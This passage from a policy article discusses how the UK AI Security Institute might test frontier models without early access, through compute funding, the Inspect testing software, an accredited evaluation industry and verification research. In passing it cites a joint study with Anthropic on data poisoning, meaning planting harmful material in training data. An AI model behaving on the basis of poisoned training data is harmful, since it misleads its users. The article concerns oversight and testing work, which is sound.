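The largest item is £750 million for a supercomputer that will join the UK government's AI Research Resource, a group of public machines for researchers. The government had already promised AISI dedicated computing time in its *UK Compute Roadmap*. AISI has used Isambard-AI, another of these machines, for research including a joint study with Anthropic on data poisoning, or planting harmful material in training data (University of Bristol, *UK Sovereign AI*). With more public computing power, it could run the largest open-weight models without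 renting American servers.

The plan also provides £18 million for research on hardware security, which might eventually help an institute protect weights that a developer lent it. At least £20 million more goes to the Scaling Inference Lab, which tests new chips and computer systems rather than AI models.

The plan therefore gives AISI more power to test the models it has, but no new way to obtain others. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting makes a similar point about British businesses in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. He says that if foreign companies control the most capable models, a country may have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

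### Proposals to widen AISI's role

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work that doesn't depend on early access. One of their proposals builds on Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. A tester supplies a set of problems, a method for the model to attempt them and rules for scoring the answers. The same test can then be run on many models. An institute that prepares its tests this way can start testing a model soon after it goes on sale.

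Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it could become the industry standard with steady government support. New testing firms would save the cost of building their own tools, and British firms could work closely with its developers.

Another proposal is for AISI to support a domestic testing industry. AISI could help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI used in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that met them. Government contracts would then provide some of these firms' first business. The British government has estimated that, with the right support, the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from more than £1 billion now.

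American developers would not have to hire a firm with a British certificate. But Faculty's role at Anthropic suggests that a private firm can sometimes get access where a government institute cannot. AISI is currently a research body, so ministers would also have to widen its mandate.

The third kind of work is research on verification, the ways to check that companies or countries are keeping an agreement about AI. For example, if the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither country. They suggest working with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, but warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly.

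Much of this research could go ahead without unreleased models, so AISI would still be useful if its early access were interrupted. But ministers would not learn from this research what the next Mythos can do.

### Whether substitutes can warn a government in time

These substitutes mostly cannot warn a government before a dangerous release if the model is closed and suddenly surpasses its predecessors. METR and embedded evaluators may see the danger early, but they have no duty to tell a foreign government. An institute could forecast the model's abilities from past trends, but a new model can far exceed a forecast, as Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

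The objection is weaker for open-weight releases, which have so far come months after closed models with similar hacking ability. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. An institute that tests a closed model on release day could therefore warn hospitals and banks several months before criminals can download a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Early access has also given the public less warning than the objection assumes, because AISI has so far published its findings after some outsiders already had the model. AISI's work on safeguards before the public can attack them is harder to replace, and METR's test of Mythos 5.1 did not cover that kind of work.
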